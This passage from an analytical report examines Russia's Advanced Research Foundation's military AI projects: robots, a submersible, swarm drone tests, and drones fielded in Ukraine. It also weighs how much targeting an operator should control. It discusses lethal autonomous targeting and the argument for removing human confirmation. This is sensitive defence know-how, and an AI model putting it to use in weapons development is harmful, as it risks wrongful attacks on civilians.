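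The platform covers the whole development process, including preparing the training data, designing the network, testing it automatically and transferring the finished program to the computer that will run it. The transfer matters because an aircraft's onboard computer is much weaker than the servers used for training. The package has ready-made solutions for 12 classes of task, including detection, classification and image interpretation. Its stated purpose is to produce software that recognises objects on the ground for future aircraft. The developers had the source code certified as free of hidden functions, and the platform supports Russian processors and operating systems, so that defence companies need not rely on foreign tools.

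Boris Vishnyakov, who heads the institute's AI department, said work on the platform began in 2018 because Russia had no other platform for training deep neural networks. If he was right, the Foundation had still not produced one two years after it opened its image contest. *В России появилась отечественная платформа для обучения нейросетей второго поколения* (2024) reported, from a Moscow Aviation Institute press release, that more than 40 Russian organisations were using the platform by October 2024, when a second version came out. The developers planned to add support for large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

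## Autonomous decisions in unmanned vehicles

Of the four AI priorities that the Foundation announced in 2018, control of autonomous systems has led to the most public trials. Because announcements use "autonomous" so loosely, it helps to separate the decisions involved. Suppose an army sends a robot to destroy an enemy truck. Someone or something has to complete five steps:

1. Sensing: detect what is nearby, such as a ditch, a wall or a vehicle.
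2. Locating: work out the robot's own position.
3. Planning: choose a route, or divide the work among several robots.
4. Choosing a target: decide that a particular object is an enemy truck and that the robot should attack it.
5. Acting: drive, fly, aim or fire.

The table shows who takes each step in four Foundation projects, according to the Foundation and its developers. Fedor is a humanoid robot, Marker is a ground vehicle and Vityaz is a deep-sea submersible. The last column covers a group of attack drones that the Foundation tested in March 2026.

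| Step | Fedor | Marker | Vityaz | Drone swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Cameras show the scene to a person | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Locating | Person | Machine | Machine | Not specified |
| Planning | Person | Person sets the destination, machine finds the way | Person sets the mission, machine avoids obstacles | Person sets the area, machines share out the work |
| Choosing a target | Person | Person, in the 2019 demonstration | No target | Machines propose, person confirms |
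| Acting | Machine copies a person | Machine | Machine | Machines, once a person confirms |

### Fedor, Marker and Vityaz

Fedor is the least autonomous of the four. In its main mode, an operator wears a sensor suit and sees through the robot's cameras, and the robot repeats the operator's movements. The software controls the motors, but the person recognises objects and decides what to do with them. This is a sensible way to make a robot's hands useful, because programming a machine to handle unfamiliar tools is very hard. Fedor became famous in 2017, when Rogozin published a video of it firing two pistols, and it flew to the International Space Station in August 2019, but neither event showed that it could choose a target.

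Marker is a more serious attempt at autonomy. The Foundation began the project in 2018 with Android Technics, the robotics company that also built Fedor. Rovery described it in *Russia's FPI unveils Marker armed UGV* as an experimental platform for testing new technology alongside special forces. Defence Blog reported in June 2020 that its makers saw it as a "construction set" for future combat robots. The research covered driving without an operator, recognising objects, aiming weapons, and working in a group with other robots and drones.

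Popular Science's *Russia's Marker robot is a testbed for its next-gen military tech* reports that in an early demonstration in 2019, Marker's turret followed the movements of an infantryman's rifle scope. The soldier chose the target and the turret only pointed at it. Marker also moved in formation with 15 small quadcopters. It later launched reconnaissance drones that could work singly or as a group, and Vitaly Davydov of the Foundation said it could also carry exploding drones as an option, according to Army Recognition.

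Most of the later trials tested driving. In October 2019 the developers announced that Marker could move through urban terrain by itself. In C4ISRNET's *Russia's robotic scout is a testbed for autonomy* (2019), Bendett linked this to Russia's experience of fighting in Syrian towns. In December 2020 a wheeled Marker drove 30 kilometres through the snow-covered Chelyabinsk region in an hour and a half. Its operators gave it only the coordinates of its destination, and a neural network interpreted its sensor data along the way, according to the Foundation's statement in DefenseMirror's *Russia Tests Modular Unmanned Ground Vehicle Prototype* (2020). Shephard Media's *Russian UGVs make headway of sorts* noted that the Foundation then reported a 100-kilometre drive in "fully autonomous mode" in summer 2021.

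Distance alone is a poor measure of this skill. Engineers who test self-driving vehicles usually count how often a person has to take over, and the Foundation does not seem to have published that number for either drive. An empty snowfield is also much easier to navigate than a road with traffic or a mined track.

The most practical trial took place at the Vostochny spaceport in October 2021. Android Technics said that one Marker spent ten days patrolling the perimeter by itself, identifying buildings and other infrastructure, and working with the security guards. The company also planned to teach it to tell friend from foe. It told TASS, in remarks carried by Army Recognition, that it would first have to enter all the staff in a database. This is feasible at a spaceport, where everyone has a pass and a stranger is probably an intruder, but it would not work on a battlefield, where a person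 missing from the database could be an enemy soldier, a civilian or a newly arrived ally.

According to Army Technology, the project ended in January 2022, a month after four Markers followed a set route together during acceptance testing. Yevgeny Dudorov, the head of Android Technics, said the most important result was the technology for autonomous groups. The Foundation had planned to hand Marker over to the Defence Ministry after the final tests, but there is no clear public record of an order.

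The Marker's only documented use in war was in February 2023, when four of the vehicles went to Ukraine, according to Army Technology. Rogozin, who had left government and was leading a group of volunteers and military advisers, publicised their arrival. There appears to be no detailed public account of what they did there. Four vehicles are enough for a field trial but far too few to equip the army.

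Vityaz had a stronger need for autonomy. Radio barely penetrates seawater, so a pilot on the surface has to steer a submersible through a cable or by sound. Sound travels about 1.5 kilometres a second in seawater, so it takes nearly 7 seconds to reach a vehicle 10 kilometres down. If the vehicle sent up an image of a rock ahead, the pilot's correction would arrive about 14 seconds later. Japan's Kaiko and the American Nereus had reached the bottom of the Mariana Trench earlier, but both were connected to their pilots by cable.

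Vityaz had no such line when it reached the bottom on 8 May 2020. The Foundation gave the depth as 10,028 metres, some 900 metres short of the trench's deepest point, and said the vehicle spent more than three hours mapping, filming and taking measurements. It said "elements of artificial intelligence" in the control system let Vityaz avoid obstacles and find its way out of confined spaces. This is the most convincing autonomy claim among the Foundation's projects, because nobody could have steered the vehicle closely from the ship, although the dive did not involve choosing targets or evading an opponent.

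### The swarm tests of 2026

On 27 March 2026 the Foundation announced a test in which a swarm of drones helped to choose a target. The vehicles in a swarm share information and divide a task among themselves. Three attack drones, each able to carry a warhead of up to 3 kilograms, found an armoured vehicle at a test site and simulated its destruction, according to TASS's *Russia successfully tests swarm drone attack tactics, developer says*. The Foundation's Centre for Special Projects ran the test with the Ministry of Industry and Trade. The drones came from Unmanned Systems, which makes the Supercam.

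The drones flew to a set area and circled while their software searched for targets. They exchanged data over a mesh network, in which each drone passes messages on to its neighbours, so the group does not depend on a central transmitter. Once the drones had identified a target, the operator confirmed the attack. One drone filmed the others' strikes before making its own.

TASS reported that the drones "operated independently", and www1.ru's *Drone Swarm vs. Armor* (2026) used similar wording in its headline, but both articles state that an operator confirmed the target. In this test, the drones searched, recognised and coordinated, while a person decided whether to attack. Neither article specifies how many runs the drones made, whether anyone jammed their signals, or whether the site contained decoys or civilian vehicles that they could have mistaken for the target.

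The value of the operator's confirmation depends on how long the operator has to think. The Foundation said one person could control up to ten drones. If, hypothetically, each drone reported two possible targets a minute, an operator controlling ten would have three seconds to assess each target. That might be enough to recognise a tank in an open field, but it would not be enough to check whether a truck half-hidden by trees was military.

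Less than three weeks later, Rostec, the state corporation that owns much of Russia's arms industry, announced a test of its own. Rostec (2026) described a system that, like the Foundation's, used Supercam-based drones, had a person confirm the target and let one operator control ten drones. A neural network set the order of attack and chose a drone to record the result. Neither Rostec's announcement nor the Foundation's statement, as TASS reported it, mentions the other organization.

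The two announcements probably describe versions of the same system. www1.ru's *Guaranteed Destruction* (2026) names the same developer for the drones and credits Rostec's engineers with improving the data transmission. The Foundation may have paid for early work that Rostec then continued, or both may have supported the company at the same time. Rostec called its test preliminary and said testing would continue, so the swarm was still a prototype in April.

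### The Foundation's AI centre

In May 2026 Alexander Filippov, the head of the Foundation's AI centre, described its work on drones. www1.ru's *Drones begin to be equipped with computer vision technologies* reported his remarks second-hand, and the original statement is hard to find. The centre's founding date and remit do not appear to be public. The centre may be new, since Edmonds and colleagues did not mention it in 2021.

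Filippov singled out computer vision combined with navigation by landscape. A drone that navigates this way compares the ground below with stored pictures or maps, so it can find its position when an enemy jams satellite signals. American Tomahawk cruise missiles used a version of this method in the 1980s, according to *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026) ("Russia's autonomous long-range weapons"), by the Ukrainian outlet AIN and the Molfar Intelligence Institute. A computer the size of a credit card can now handle this kind of navigation.

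According to Filippov, a developer with Foundation support had also produced a neural network algorithm that lets a drone "autonomously hit a moving target" without satellite signals. The algorithm locates and hits the target, but he did not specify who chooses it. In many drones of this kind, the operator marks an object on a screen and the software follows it. Others search for a target themselves, and Filippov's description could fit either type.

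He also named swarm control as a main trend and said the Foundation was developing systems that use it. He judged a swarm by how deeply its drones coordinate and whether the group can finish its task after losing some of them. The March test reportedly involved three drones and no losses, so it did not test the second, harder criterion.

### How much should the operator decide?

The Foundation's officials expect people to do less and less of the fighting. In 2020 Davydov, then its deputy director, said that robots would eventually replace human fighters because they can act faster, more accurately and more selectively. Alexander Kondratyev, who heads the Centre for Special Projects, told TASS in March 2026 that many missions require a swarm that works "without direct operator intervention", assigning its own roles and adapting as conditions change. In his centre's test an operator still confirmed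 the target, so he was describing a goal beyond what that test demonstrated.

The Defence Ministry's official position is more cautious. Bendett (2023), in *Russian military debates AI development and use*, found that ministry officials wanted a "human in the loop", with a person making the final decision. A ministry document of March 2023 made human control a principle for many military uses of AI. Bendett also found that some Russian experts thought the military intended to let machines make decisions eventually, and he doubted that people could keep deciding correctly as combat sped up.

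Some of the ministry's researchers argued for human control on technical grounds. They reasoned that a network trained on examples from experts' knowledge and official manuals would miss the inventive or risky solutions that a good commander, drawing on a lifetime of experience, finds under pressure. This is a reasonable argument against letting a machine command a battle, although AI systems have become far better at finding new solutions since 2023. It is much weaker against letting a drone pick out a tank, which requires little inventiveness. The more relevant worry for that task is that the drone will attack the wrong thing.

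That worry remains even with a person in the loop. AIN and Molfar cite research by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute on "automation bias", the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation over one's own judgement. As software proposes targets faster, operators have less time to check each one, and in the extreme case they only press the button. A person "on the loop" does even less, watching and stepping in only to stop an attack the machine has begun, and a person "out of the loop" has no part in the attack after launch.

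The case for removing the operator is mainly practical. Jamming cuts the radio link between drone and operator, and a drone that needs permission to strike cannot attack without that link. In October 2026 Vyacheslav Pshikhopov, the director of a Russian robotics institute, told the Defence Ministry's own television channel, Zvezda (2026), that one advantage of AI is that a drone can decide without waiting for the operator's command.

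AIN and Molfar believe that no technical barrier to full autonomy remains. They argue that using cheap drones in large numbers would make up for even a 25% error rate. That is true if the only aim is to hit enough targets. But if 100 drones each had a 25% chance of choosing the wrong object, about 25 would do so, and sending more drones would increase the number of wrong attacks.

### What Russia has put into the field

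The V2U, a Russian drone that carries a warhead of up to 3 kilograms, is the most advanced case. Bondar judges that it is probably fully autonomous, mainly because later units lacked communications equipment. Ukrainian specialists found mobile-network modems in V2Us that their forces intercepted in June and July 2025, but nothing in those from October and November that could receive an operator's approval for a strike.

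The best evidence that the V2U chooses its own targets is its software, which reportedly includes a neural network trained to recognise vehicles, infrastructure and people. Bondar also cites an incident from May 2025 in which seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. This happened before the versions without modems appeared, so an operator could have intervened. The lack of a modem in later versions does not prove that they choose their own targets, because a drone flying to fixed coordinates would not need one either. The V2U's powerful onboard computer is also weak evidence, since navigating by camera takes computing power too.

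The Institute for the Study of War, a US research organisation, was more cautious in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (June 2025), concluding that neither Russia nor Ukraine had used AI drones at scale. Yet it described a Russian swarm drone, almost certainly the V2U, that reportedly needed no operator to authorise a strike, and it reported 30 to 50 launches a day in test groups of two to six. Its caution was therefore about how widely the armies used such drones and how mature they were, and it did not rule out that a drone able to strike without an operator's approval already existed.

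Russian drones have advanced since then. In September 2026 an adviser to Ukraine's president said Russia had overtaken Ukraine in using neural networks for drones, according to BFM.ru (2026). Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* describes the Geran-4, a drone Russia introduced in 2026, as able to detect and strike targets by itself. Ukrainian officials and media have first-hand experience of these weapons, but they have a reason to stress the threat when asking for help.

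Most of the AI in everyday use is simpler. The Molniya, a cheap attack drone made of foam and plywood, follows an object its operator has selected, even if the radio link fails. According to Bondar, volunteers working in garages started the project, and the state paid for mass production only after the drone had proved effective. In September 2025 Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 of one Molniya model, compared with about 400 Lancet drones, which each cost at least ten times as much.

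Companies with money and official backing did not always succeed. The Kronshtadt Group, which relied on state contracts, began promoting plans for drone swarms in 2021. Bondar found no evidence that any such swarms reached the battlefield, and by August 2025 industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy. The Lancet is a partial exception to her pattern, since its maker, ZALA Aero, has ties to the Kalashnikov arms group. But ZALA also sells drones to civilian customers, and its military software seems to share a design with the program it uses to inspect pipelines and power lines.

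Bondar's accounts of the V2U, the Molniya, the Lancet and Kronshtadt's drones do not involve the Foundation, but they suggest why a fund like it might struggle in wartime. The Foundation's full projects run for years, whereas the Molniya's designers were in close contact with the soldiers who used it and could change a plywood wing in days.

Developers also need pictures from real combat to train their networks, and the Defence Ministry has begun to supply them directly. In October 2026 it announced a service that gives drone makers access to recordings of drones in combat (CNews, 2026, citing Kommersant). Forty companies had registered. The service checks that their work is complete and follows a single classification scheme for recognition data. A common scheme makes it easier to combine data from different companies and compare their programs, which is close to what the Foundation was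 supposed to plan for in 2018.

No public source firmly links the Foundation to an unmanned system that Russian forces use in quantity. The four Markers in Ukraine are the only direct link to the battlefield, and the Supercam swarm was still in testing in April 2026. If the Foundation has made a hidden contribution, it is most likely the algorithm Filippov described, because developers can copy guidance software from one drone to another without outsiders noticing. AIN and Molfar report that a single Russian navigation module, Susanin, already works in the Geran-4, Geran-5 and Molniya. If Foundation-funded software has spread the same way, public sources might not show it.
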